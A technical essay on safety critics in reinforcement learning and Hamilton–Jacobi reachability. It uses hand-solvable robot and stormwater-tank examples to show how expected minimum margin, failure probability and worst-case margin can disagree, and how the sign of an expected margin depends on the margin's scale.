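# Expected safety margin, safety probability and worst-case margin: worked counterexamples

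## Safety margins, the discounted safety equation and three ways to read it

A safety critic is a learned function that scores how close a system, such as a robot or a vehicle, will come to failure. Engineers use it to judge whether a situation is still recoverable and to block actions that would make it unrecoverable. Safety critics combine Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set of starting conditions from which a system can avoid failure, and reinforcement learning offers ways to estimate that set when an exact calculation is impractical.

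In a system without randomness, a negative score means that the system will fail. Under random dynamics, the score could be read as an average margin, as information about the probability of failure, or as a worst-case margin. The same state can be safe under one reading and unsafe under another. Systems small enough to solve by hand show where and why this happens.

### States, policies and margins

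Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away from it. The robot's state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In this example, position is enough, though a real robot's state would also include speed. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "drive until the sensor reads 3 metres, then brake". Unless stated otherwise, the policy is chosen before the robot sets off and does not change.

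The safety margin l(s) is a number for each state s that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. For the robot, a natural margin is the distance to the wall in metres minus 2. At 4 metres the margin is 2, at 2 metres it is 0 (just safe), and at 1 metre it is −1. By contrast, the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses a cost that is positive in failure states, so its formulas have a maximum where a margin formula has a minimum.

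A trajectory is the sequence of states from the start onward, and the minimum margin Z is the lowest safety margin along it. If the robot passes through 4, 3 and 1 metres, its margins are 2, 1 and −1, so Z is −1. If it then backs away to 10 metres, Z is still −1. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead sums rewards over time, so the retreat could make up for the violation.

A good margin now says little about Z. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not failed yet, but no action can save it. What a critic should report is therefore the lowest margin from the present state onward:

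V(s) = min{l(s₀), l(s₁), l(s₂), …}, with s₀ = s.

In a deterministic system each state has exactly one successor under the policy, so V(s) is a single number. It is zero or more exactly when every state on the path is safe. Its size is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have or, if V(s) is negative, the depth of its worst violation.

### Why the plain recursion is unsuited to learning

The lowest margin from here onward is either the margin here or the lowest margin from the next state onward, whichever is smaller. Writing s' for the next state, this gives

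V(s) = min{l(s), V(s')}.

A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the value of its successor. Reinforcement learning solves such equations by starting with a guess for V, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. For ordinary discounted sums of rewards, this works from any starting guess because the update is a contraction.

An update B, which turns one function V into another function BV, is a contraction if there is a constant κ below 1 such that

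‖BV − BW‖ ≤ κ‖V − W‖

for every pair of functions V and W. The bars denote the largest difference between the two functions over all states. Each round of updating shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least the factor κ, so all guesses end up at the same place. The equation then has one solution, and repetition finds it.

The plain safety recursion has no such property. Suppose the robot has parked 4 metres from the wall and will never move again. Its next state is the same as its current state, so the recursion becomes V = min{2, V}. The correct value is 2, but every number below 2 also satisfies the equation. A learner that starts with V = −7 will compute min{2, −7} = −7 at every update and keep treating the parked robot as unsafe.

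Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that any constant below the lowest possible margin solves the equation in every state. The standard remedy, when the dynamics are available on a grid, is to start from V = l and let the values fall. This helps less with a neural network, because its estimates can drop too low during training and nothing then raises them. Castellano and colleagues found the same defect in a version of the problem with only two labels, safe and unsafe, where one solution labels every action in every state unsafe. They kept the undiscounted equation and avoided that solution by using data already known to be safe. Most other work on safety critics has changed the equation.

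### The discounted safety equation

The change is a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of the future. Akametalu and colleagues subtracted an upper bound from all margins before discounting and added it back afterwards. They had considered multiplying the original margins by a factor that shrinks with time and then taking the lowest result, but this would shrink a distant positive margin, such as 2, towards zero. That margin would then be more likely to be the minimum, when discounting should make it count for less.

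The form that later work took up comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. For a fixed policy it reads

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), V(s')}.

The value is a weighted sum in which the present margin alone has weight 1 − γ and the old recursion has weight γ. At γ = 1 the equation reduces to the old recursion. Fisac and colleagues checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about five continuous state variables.

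The parked robot shows what the new term does. With γ = 0.9, the equation is V = 0.2 + 0.9 min{2, V}, and its only solution is 2. A learner that starts at −7 moves to −6.1, then to −5.29, and continues towards 2. Its distance from 2 shrinks by one tenth at each step, from 9 to 8.1 to 7.29.

The general proof applies the update to two guesses V and W. The term (1 − γ) l(s) is the same for both and cancels. Capping two numbers at the same level l(s) cannot push them further apart, so the results in state s differ by at most γ|V(s') − W(s')|, which is at most γ‖V − W‖. The update is therefore a contraction with κ = γ. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also prove this for random next states, using the fact that the average of several differences never exceeds the largest of them. At γ = 0.9, any initial error shrinks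 to less than a hundredth of its size after 44 rounds of updating.

Authors still give contraction as the reason for discounting, as in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). But Castellano and colleagues object that a discount makes the critic less accurate, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different discounting that preserves the sign of the value.

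### The discount factor as a chance of continuing

Hsu and colleagues read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. In state s, the episode ends at once with probability 1 − γ, and the score is then the current margin l(s). With probability γ it continues, and the score is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state. Averaging the two scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives the discounted safety equation.

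Under this reading, the episode ends at a random time T, and T = k has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. The average number of further steps is γ/(1 − γ), which grows as γ approaches 1. It is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

Now let the robot follow a deterministic path through three states. It starts at 4 metres (state a, margin 2), rolls on to 3 metres (state b, margin 1) and comes to rest for good at 1 metre (state c, margin −1). Without discounting, the value of a is the lowest of the three margins, −1. With γ = 0.9, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

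- V(c) = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × min{−1, V(c)}, whose only solution is −1.
- V(b) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −1} = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.
- V(a) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × min{2, −0.8} = 0.2 − 0.72 = −0.52.

At γ = 0.99, the value of a is about −0.95, which has the correct sign but is closer to zero than the true value of −1. At γ = 0.5, it is +1, which has the wrong sign.

Averaging over the random end time also gives −0.52. The episode stops in a with probability 0.1, when the lowest margin so far is 2. It stops in b with probability 0.09, when the lowest margin is 1. With the remaining probability of 0.81 it reaches c, where the lowest margin is −1. The average is 0.2 + 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.52. The two calculations agree because the margins only fall along this path. When margins rise before they fall, the results can differ, because the equation compares the present margin with a next-state value that is already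 an average over end times.

### Three readings under random dynamics

Suppose part of the warehouse floor is wet. From 4 metres, the robot now brakes with probability 0.9 and comes to rest at 3 metres. With probability 0.1 it skids and comes to rest at 1 metre. These are transition probabilities, the chances of moving from a given state to each possible next state under the policy. For any state, they add up to 1.

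Z is now random. It is 1 if the brakes hold and −1 if the robot skids. There are three usual ways to combine these two values into a single score for the starting state.

The expected reading uses the expected minimum margin, U(s) = E[Z], which is the average of Z over trajectories, weighted by their probability and without discounting. For the wet floor, U = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 metres. Ganai and colleagues read the safety recursion this way when the dynamics or the policy are random, and describe the value as an expected maximum cost. They warn that such a value is of no use for a hard constraint, because a random policy will probably have some chance of a violation from most states.

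The chance-constrained reading uses only the safety probability, P(Z ≥ 0), regardless of how far Z is from zero. The failure probability is 1 − P(Z ≥ 0), and a chance constraint requires it to be at most a chosen level δ. The wet floor has a failure probability of 0.1, so it meets a chance constraint with δ = 0.2 but violates one with δ = 0.05.

Research on stochastic systems often starts from this reading. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) defines probabilistic safety as the probability of staying within a safe set for a given number of steps. The verification problem in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) is to determine whether that probability reaches a required threshold from every initial state.

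An average can also express a probability if the margin is 1 in each safe state and 0 in each failure. The lowest margin along a trajectory is then 1 if the robot never fails and 0 if it does, so its average is the safety probability. Ganai and colleagues describe the reverse, a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, from which a critic can learn the probability of failure. If the episode ends at the random time T, the average of the lowest margin up to and including T is the discounted safety probability S, the chance of no failure in that period. For the wet floor at γ = 0.9, S is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

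The worst-case reading uses the worst-case margin R(s), which is the lowest margin over all trajectories that the disturbances can produce, regardless of their probability. In a finite system, R(s) is the lowest margin of any state that the robot can reach from s through transitions of positive probability. For the wet floor, R = −1, and it would still be −1 if the chance of a skid were one in a million.

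Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses this worst-case reading. Akametalu and colleagues set the problem up as a game in which a controller tries to keep the system away from a target set and a disturbance, such as wind, is the opponent. A state is safe only if the controller can keep the system away from that set under every disturbance within the allowed bounds. The two-label critic of Castellano and colleagues is also worst-case, because for a given policy it marks a state unsafe whenever failure has any positive probability. Ganai and colleagues warn that guarding against the worst disturbance can make a controller excessively cautious, and they regard random dynamics as the more reasonable setting.

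So one wet floor scores 0.8 metres, 90 percent or −1 metre. Each figure correctly answers a different question.

### What "expected discounted minimum margin" can mean

Even under the expected reading, what a discounted critic computes depends on the order in which it applies the average over trajectories, the discount and the minimum. The phrase "expected discounted minimum margin" does not specify that order.

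The mirror image of this problem appears in work on maximum rewards. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the value of an action as the expected maximum of the discounted rewards along a trajectory, but its update takes the larger of the present reward and the discounted expected future value, so it averages before taking the maximum rather than after. *To the Max* (2024) calls it an open question whether any such update can learn maximum-reward returns in a random setting. Its method adds an auxiliary variable that carries information about past rewards from step to step.

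For margins, at least four quantities fit the phrase:

- The random-horizon expected minimum G. Draw a trajectory and a random end time T, note the lowest margin up to and including T, and average over both: G(s) = E[min{l(s₀), …, l(s_T)}].
- The averaged path value F. Treat each complete trajectory as if it were a deterministic path, apply the discounted safety equation along it to get one number, and average those numbers over trajectories.
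- The outside-expectation value V_out, which solves V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ E[min{l(s), V(s')}]. Here the present margin meets each possible next value separately, and the average comes afterwards.
- The inside-expectation value V_in, which solves V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), E[V(s')]}. Here the next values are averaged before a single comparison with the present margin.

The contraction argument applies to the equations for both V_out and V_in, so each has exactly one solution for a given γ. Both also appear in practice. Rao and colleagues write the discounted equation with the expectation inside the minimum, which for a fixed policy gives V_in. A learner without access to the transition probabilities tends towards V_out. At each visit to s, it observes one next state s', computes the target (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), V(s')}, and moves its estimate a small way towards that target. Over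 many visits, the estimate settles near the average of these targets, and the minimum is taken within each target before averaging.

For the wet floor with γ = 0.9, all four quantities equal 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. Both possible next values, 1 and −1, are below the present margin of 2, so the minimum is always the next value and the order of operations does not matter. The order can matter when some next values are above the present margin and others are below it.

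### Why small solvable systems are enough

Statements about safety critics tend to be implicitly general. "If the expected minimum margin is positive, the system will not fail" is a claim about every system, every policy and every choice of margin, so a single system with a positive expected minimum margin and some chance of failure refutes it. In the wet floor example, the expected minimum margin U is 0.8, yet the robot skids into failure one time in ten. Three states are enough for a counterexample, but it must satisfy all the conditions of the claim. Here, the transition probabilities must add up to 1, the margins must have the right sign in every state, and all the quantities compared must use the same policy and starting state.

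Solving a system by hand also avoids training error, which larger experiments cannot, so any disagreement between the three readings comes from their definitions. Hsu and colleagues trained neural networks on two versions of a simulated car that had to reach a target without leaving its permitted area. The simulation had no noise, so the three readings could not disagree. Even so, the learned values had false-success rates of 6.6 and 7.9 percent, where a false success means that the network predicted success but the car failed. In a large noisy system, it is hard to tell whether a given mistake comes from this kind of error or from a difference between the expected margin and the failure probability.

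Small examples cannot show how often a disagreement occurs in real robots or how large it usually is. They also cannot establish that an inequality between two readings always holds, no matter how many examples satisfy it, because that requires a proof covering all systems.

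## How averaging lets a good margin offset a likely failure, and a rare failure outweigh safety

On the wet floor, the expected minimum margin U was positive although the robot failed one time in ten. U can also be positive when failure is far more likely than that, and it can be negative in a system that almost never fails.

Three one-step systems show both cases. They use a stormwater tank instead of the wall, because the robot cannot get closer to the wall than 0 metres, so its margin cannot fall below −2. The tank's safety margin is the room left in it, in cubic metres, and a negative margin is the volume by which the water exceeds its capacity. The tank starts with room to spare, and a single storm either leaves that room unchanged or overfills the tank. Both outcomes are absorbing, meaning that nothing changes afterwards. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

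### A positive value with an 80 percent chance of failure

System 1 starts with a margin of 10. With probability 0.2 it stays at 10, and with probability 0.8 it goes to −1. The minimum margin Z is therefore either 10 or −1, and its average is

U = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

The tank has an 80 percent chance of overflowing in a storm and its worst-case margin R is −1, but anyone who takes a positive U to mean "safe" will still approve it.

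The discounted values are higher still. An absorbing state's value is its own margin, so the possible next values are 10 and −1.

- V_out = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.2 × min{10, 10} + 0.8 × min{10, −1}) = 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.08.
- V_in averages the next values to 1.2 before comparing them with the present margin of 10. The smaller number is 1.2, and the result is again 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.08.
- For G, the episode ends at the start with probability 0.1, when the lowest margin is 10. Otherwise the lowest margin averages 1.2, so G = 1 + 1.08 = 2.08.
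- F scores the safe path at 10 and the failing path at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.08.

Because the failing path scores 0.1, even a tank certain to overflow would have a positive value here. Discounting causes that part of the problem. But U involves no discounting and is still positive, so averaging alone is enough to produce a positive value despite the failure.

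In the sum for U, the safe outcome contributes 2 and the failures subtract only 0.8. When margins are averaged, one storm that leaves 10 cubic metres free cancels ten overflows of 1 cubic metre each, even though the room left over in a real tank during one storm cannot hold the water from another.

### How likely a failure can be before U turns negative

Let M be the starting margin, which the system keeps if it stays safe. Let d be the depth of the failure, so that a failure has margin −d, and let p be the failure probability. Then

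U = (1 − p)M − pd = M − p(M + d).

The expected safety margin is positive exactly when the failure probability p is below M/(M + d). For System 1 this threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Its failure probability is 80 percent, so its expected margin is positive.

For any failure probability p below 1, the expected margin U is positive if the starting margin M is greater than pd/(1 − p), where d is the depth of the failure. If a tank overflows by 1 cubic metre in 99 percent of storms, a starting margin of 100 cubic metres gives U = 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 = 0.01. Similarly, for any p above zero, U is negative if d is greater than M(1 − p)/p. Without further information, we can therefore conclude from a positive U only that failure is not certain, and from a negative U only that failure is possible.

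The same rule holds for systems with many outcomes if M is the average of Z over safe trajectories and d is the average depth over failing ones. In *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013) split an average this way for a simulated chemical reaction that settles at either a high or a low number of molecules. They required the number to rise above 300 within 10 time units and stay there for 15, and scored each run by how far it exceeded or missed that target. Successful runs averaged 169.89 and failed runs −239.52, so the overall average becomes negative when the failure probability exceeds about 41 percent. The estimated failure probability was about 54 percent, and the overall average was −53.15. With the same two averages and a failure probability of 45 percent, the overall average would still be negative, although most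 runs would succeed.

Bartocci and colleagues also warn that the average score can be high when success is unlikely, but they found that the average score and the probability of success usually rise and fall together. The correlation was 0.97 when they varied one reaction rate and 0.84 when they varied the required number of molecules. Such a correlation helps in comparing versions of one design, but it isn't enough to determine the failure probability from a given average.

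### A negative value for a system that rarely fails

System 2 starts with a margin of 1. With probability 0.999 it stays there, and with probability 0.001 a cloudburst takes it to −2000. The failure probability is 0.1 percent, and

U = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−2000) = 0.999 − 2 = −1.001.

All four discounted values are 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1.001) = −0.8009. The threshold M/(M + d) is 1/2001, or about 0.05 percent, and the failure probability is twice that. System 1 fails 800 times as often as System 2, but a critic that blocks states with negative values would allow System 1 and block System 2.

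The same disagreement occurs in finance. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets on a fall. The trader is consistent, because a rise is more likely but a fall could be very large. An option with less than one chance in 1,000 of paying out can be worth buying, just as a rare large margin can outweigh frequent small failures.

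*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without a fault. Any driving policy that crashes more often than once in 100 million miles then has a negative expected return. This is the threshold M/(M + d) with M = 1 and d = 100 million. The company chose that ratio as a judgement about harm. With a safety margin, the ratio usually comes from whatever the sensor measures, and nobody has decided that a cubic metre of spare room should cancel a cubic metre of overflow.

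A negative U does not require a deep failure. System 3 starts with a margin of 0.005, which is 5 litres of room. It stays there with probability 0.99 and goes to −1 with probability 0.01:

U = 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.00495 − 0.01 = −0.00505.

The discounted value is −0.004045. An overflow here is as deep as in System 1 but 80 times rarer. U is negative because there is so little spare room to offset the overflow, and the threshold is only about 0.5 percent. Measuring in litres would multiply every margin by 1,000 without changing the signs, but a change of scale that treats spare room and overflow differently can reverse them.

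According to *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025), learned reachability critics usually produce surrogate values that do not correspond to the actual safety probability and can make a controller too cautious. Systems 2 and 3 fit that description if the failure probability must be, for example, at most 5 percent. System 1 shows that the mismatch can also make a controller too permissive.

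### What happens when the value comes from samples

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. In practice, an engineer often estimates U from rollouts, which are complete runs of the system from its starting state. For System 1, the average of 1,000 rollouts will usually lie within 0.3 of the true value of 1.2, so more data only confirms that U is positive.

For System 2, the probability that 1,000 independent rollouts contain no failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In that case every rollout has a minimum margin of 1, so the estimated expected margin is +1 and the data contain no variation that might raise suspicion. The probability of exactly one failure is also about 0.37, and the estimate is then (999 − 2000)/1000 = −1.001, which is the true value. Two failures give −3.002, and any sample with at least one failure gives a negative estimate.

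A critic that learns from one transition at a time has a related problem. Suppose it uses the update rule in *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on safety for humanoid robots, and closes 1 percent of the gap to each sampled target. Suppose also that it already has the right values for both outcomes of System 2. A single failure lowers its estimate for the starting state from 1 to about −17, and the estimate becomes positive again after 288 safe transitions. Failures occur about once in 1,000 transitions, so the estimate is positive roughly three quarters of the time, even though its long-run average is the correct −0.8009.

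Reliable estimates need many more rollouts as failures become rarer. For N rollouts, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the relative standard error of an estimated probability p as the square root of (1 − p)/(Np). A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 rollouts for System 2's failure probability, and about 10¹¹ for a probability of one in a billion. Estimating U for System 2 to the same relative precision takes about 400,000 rollouts, because U = 1 − 2001p magnifies the relative error in p.

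Rare failures are also hard to detect in larger simulations. In *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026), a structure has about a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of failing. Of 30 simulations with 16,000 samples each, 70 percent contained no failure. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

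Better methods can reduce the amount of data needed. Uesato and colleagues used records of earlier, less reliable versions of an agent to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, and tested those. Across five humanoid agents, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from about 110,000 to 33. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves that learning from individual transitions can need exponentially less data than averaging whole rollouts. But that advantage depends on how the states connect. In System 2, a single rare transition leads straight to the failure, so both methods in effect count how often that transition occurs.

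After 1,000 rollouts without a failure, the failure probability is at most about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence, however deep an unseen failure might be. The same test record gives a lower limit on U only if the maximum depth of a failure is known. If that depth is 2000, the limit is about −5. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for chatbots and AI agents that puts an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a substantively new kind of failure, and updates the bound as testing continues. Taleb similarly argues that errors in a model do little damage to yes-or-no forecasts but a lot to estimates of payoffs.

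### Whether deeper failures should count for more

A defender of the expected margin could reply that System 2's negative value is appropriate, because an overflow of 2,000 cubic metres may flood a neighbourhood, while 1 cubic metre makes a puddle. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) make this case with a stormwater example in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*. They argue that a probability indicates how likely a harmful event is but can quantify the harm only to a limited extent.

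*Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2017) gives evidence for this from power grids. It limited the probability of exceeding a grid's operating limits, then measured the size of the violations in 2,000 simulated samples. Stricter probability limits generally led to smaller violations, but not at every step, and the paper recommends controlling size directly. Taleb writes that some kinds of damage have no typical size. In one of his examples, a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.15, the average event beyond any high threshold is more than seven times as large as the threshold.

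So it is reasonable to count the depth of a failure if harm grows roughly in proportion to depth and somebody bears the total over many events. A city that pays to clean up every cubic metre of overflow should care about the expected overflow per storm. This is 0.8 cubic metres for System 1 and 2 cubic metres for System 2, so System 2 is the worse tank for that city.

However, this argument covers only margins below zero. U also increases with margins above zero, which severity does not justify. Systems 1 and 3 have failures of the same depth, but System 1 fails 80 times as often, so it cannot be the safer of the two however severity is weighed. Yet its U is 1.2, while System 3's is −0.00505.

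In Chapman and colleagues' approach, a designer who has no preference among safe trajectories can set the score to zero everywhere inside the safe region, and one who prefers to stay far from the boundary can let it vary there. Setting it to zero means averaging min{Z, 0} instead of Z, so a good storm cannot offset a bad one. An integrated chance constraint works the same way and, as *ON Integrated Chance Constraints in ALM for Pension Funds* (2015) explains, measures the expected size of a shortfall and not only its probability. It is called integrated because, as *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) shows, the expected size of a violation equals the probability that the violation exceeds s, integrated over all s from zero upwards. In System 2 that probability is 0.001 for every s below 2000, so the expected violation is 2.

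Much of safe reinforcement learning avoids the offset in a similar way. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines safety costs between 0 and 1, so the cost of a safe step can't go below 0.

Chapman and colleagues' own measure averages the largest cost over a chosen fraction of cases, taking the worst ones. The table shows the same average for the tank's margins over the worst tenth of storms.

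| | Failure probability | U | Expected overflow | Average Z in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
| System 2 | 0.1% | −1.001 | 2 | −19.01 |
| System 3 | 1% | −0.00505 | 0.01 | −0.0955 |

Both severity measures rank System 2 as the worst and System 3 as the best. U puts System 1 first.

Even when spare room counts as zero, the expected overflow doesn't measure how likely an overflow is. System 1 has an expected overflow of 0.8 cubic metres, but so would a tank that overflows by 800 cubic metres once in 1,000 storms. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to expected costs because rare severe events and frequent mild ones count as equal. They propose a separate measure of severity, based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

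Sometimes the requirement is a probability. Before the two Mars Exploration Rovers entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the course by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a threshold. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, report thresholds of 91 percent for Spirit and 96 percent for Opportunity. An engineer could try to express the second threshold as an average margin by scoring every safe landing 1 and every failure −24, because the failure probability allowed, M/(M + d), is then 4 percent. But if safe landings at another site score 10, the same penalty allows a failure probability of 29 percent. Ono and colleagues call such penalties arbitrary and constrain the probability directly. An average can limit the failure probability only with extra information,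 such as bounds on Z.

A more practical defence of averaging is that depth helps a system learn. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) trained a simulated robot to keep returning to a blue and a green region within fixed time limits. After 1,200 training episodes, the policy trained to maximise the probability of success never completed the task, while the policy trained to maximise the average score always did. The score measured how well or badly each run met the requirement, so the second policy got partial credit for near misses, whereas the first got no reward until a run succeeded. Jones and colleagues note that with unlimited training, the first policy would have been at least as likely to succeed as the second.

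They also prove that in some systems the policy with the best average score also has the highest probability of success. The proof covers tasks that need to succeed only at some point, rather than stay safe at every moment. In the proof, the probability of success rises while the average scores of successful and failed runs stay fixed, whereas the average margin of a safe run is 10 in System 1 and 0.005 in System 3.

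Bartocci and colleagues used both quantities at once. They searched for the reaction rate with the highest average score, but penalised any rate whose probability of success fell below 0.75. Over ten searches, the chosen rates averaged 998, against a maximum of 1,000, with an average score of 349 and a success probability of 1.

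## Why the sign of an expected margin depends on the margin's scale

A positive expected minimum margin U can become negative if an engineer measures the water level instead of the volume, or uses a gauge that stops at some maximum reading, even though the tank, the storms and the definition of failure stay the same. Measuring in litres instead of cubic metres does not change the sign of U.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

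Let φ be a nondecreasing function that converts old margins into new ones, keeping zero at zero and negative margins negative. For example, a gauge that stops at 1 has φ(x) = min{x, 1}.

The new margin in state s is φ(l(s)). Because φ preserves order, the state with the lowest old margin on a trajectory also has the lowest new one, so the new minimum margin is φ(Z), which is negative exactly when Z is. The same trajectories therefore fail, and the failure probability does not change. The worst-case margin R likewise becomes φ(R), which is negative exactly when R is.

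U becomes E[φ(Z)], the average of the converted values, and nothing ties its sign to the sign of E[Z]. In System 1, Z is 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8, so U is 1.2. If the gauge stops at 1,

U = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

The tank still overflows in 80 percent of storms. For a gauge that stops at c cubic metres, U is 0.2c − 0.8, which changes sign at c = 4. The discounted value is 0.28c − 0.72, which changes sign at about c = 2.6. When c is 3, U is −0.2 and the discounted value is 0.12, so even these two can have opposite signs.

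Caps like this are normal in practice. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) trains robots to avoid failures such as spilling a bag, using camera images that people have labelled as safe or failed. The paper points out that the learned margin must be bounded for the discounted safety equation to have exactly one solution, and suggests clipping it or passing it through tanh, a smooth function that maps every number to between −1 and 1. In System 1, tanh turns the margins of 10 and −1 into about 1 and −0.76, and U becomes about −0.41.

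Rao and colleagues multiply every margin by a scale factor K. This multiplies every value of the safety critic by K too, so it cannot change a sign. Their convergence proof needs a large K, and they advise tuning it as high as is practical. But they also build an increasing function into the margin to make it similar in size to the task rewards. If that function is curved and the next state is random, the choice of function can affect which states get a negative value.

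### Getting either sign from the same system

A simple way to change the scale is to multiply positive margins by a and negative margins by b, where a and b are both above zero. Write Z⁺ for the larger of Z and 0, and Z⁻ for the larger of −Z and 0. The first is the spare room on a safe trajectory and the second is the depth of a failure. Then

U = a E[Z⁺] − b E[Z⁻].

If failures and strictly positive minimum margins both have positive probability, E[Z⁺] and E[Z⁻] are both above zero. U is then positive when a/b is greater than E[Z⁻]/E[Z⁺] and negative when it is smaller, so the choice of a and b can give U either sign. For System 1, U changes sign at a/b = 0.8/2 = 0.4.

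An ordinary choice of sensor can cause such a change. Suppose System 1's tank has a surface of 10 square metres, so 10 cubic metres of spare room puts the water 1 metre below the rim. Any overflow collects in a pit of 2 square metres, where 1 cubic metre stands half a metre deep. An engineer who measures levels in metres gets U = 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, while one who measures volumes in cubic metres gets 1.2.

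The table gives U for the three tanks on three scales. In the last column, the margin is 1 for every safe state and −1 for every failure.

| | Failure probability | U in cubic metres | U with spare room tripled | U with margins of 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80% | 1.2 | 5.2 | −0.6 |
| System 2 | 0.1% | −1.001 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| System 3 | 1% | −0.00505 | 0.00485 | 0.98 |

Moving from cubic metres to margins of 1 and −1 reverses all three signs.

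Bartocci and colleagues stress that the function used to score a signal is an integral part of the requirement, and that a different function gives a different measure of robustness. Their chemical reaction, for example, had an average score of −53.15, but counting each molecule above the target of 300 as 1.7 molecules would raise the average to about +1 for the same simulated runs.

The sign of U cannot be changed in this way in two cases. If failure is impossible, U is zero or more on every scale. If failure is possible but Z is never above zero, as in a tank that starts exactly full, U is negative on every scale. An engineer who required U ≥ 0 on every scale would therefore accept only systems that cannot fail, which is the same as requiring R ≥ 0.

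A less strict alternative replaces the average with a quantile. The 5 percent quantile of Z is the highest level that Z falls below with probability at most 5 percent. It is −1 for System 1, 1 for System 2 and 0.005 for System 3. This quantile is zero or more exactly when the failure probability is at most 5 percent, so requiring it to be zero or more is a chance constraint with δ = 0.05.

Converting the margins and then taking a quantile also gives the same result as taking the quantile and then converting it. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, called this property ordinal covariance and used it with two others to characterise quantiles. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *One axiom to rule them all*, showed that this property alone characterises quantiles if it holds for all increasing conversions, including those that move zero, with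 a condition on how the conversions may jump. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) extends the question to risk measures in general and defines the group of conversions for which each one has the property. An average has it only for straight-line conversions, such as cubic metres to litres.

### Two-valued margins and the hidden chance constraint

The effect of scale is easiest to see when the margin has only two values, M in every safe state and −d in every failure. The lowest margin up to the random end time T is then M if no failure has occurred by T, and −d otherwise. The first case has probability S, the discounted safety probability, so

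V = M·S − d(1 − S).

This is the random-horizon expected minimum G, and the other three discounted values equal it. In a safe state, M is the highest possible value, so the minimum in the equation is always the next value. In a failure state, −d is the lowest possible value, so the minimum is always the present margin. Averaging before the minimum therefore gives the same result as averaging after it.

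Rearranging gives V = (M + d)S − d, which is positive exactly when

S > d/(M + d).

A critic that approves states with a positive value thus applies a chance constraint to failure before time T. The permitted failure probability is M/(M + d), the same threshold as for U, and it depends only on the two margins the designer chose. A designer who chose those margins as volumes in cubic metres has therefore also set the permitted failure probability, without intending to.

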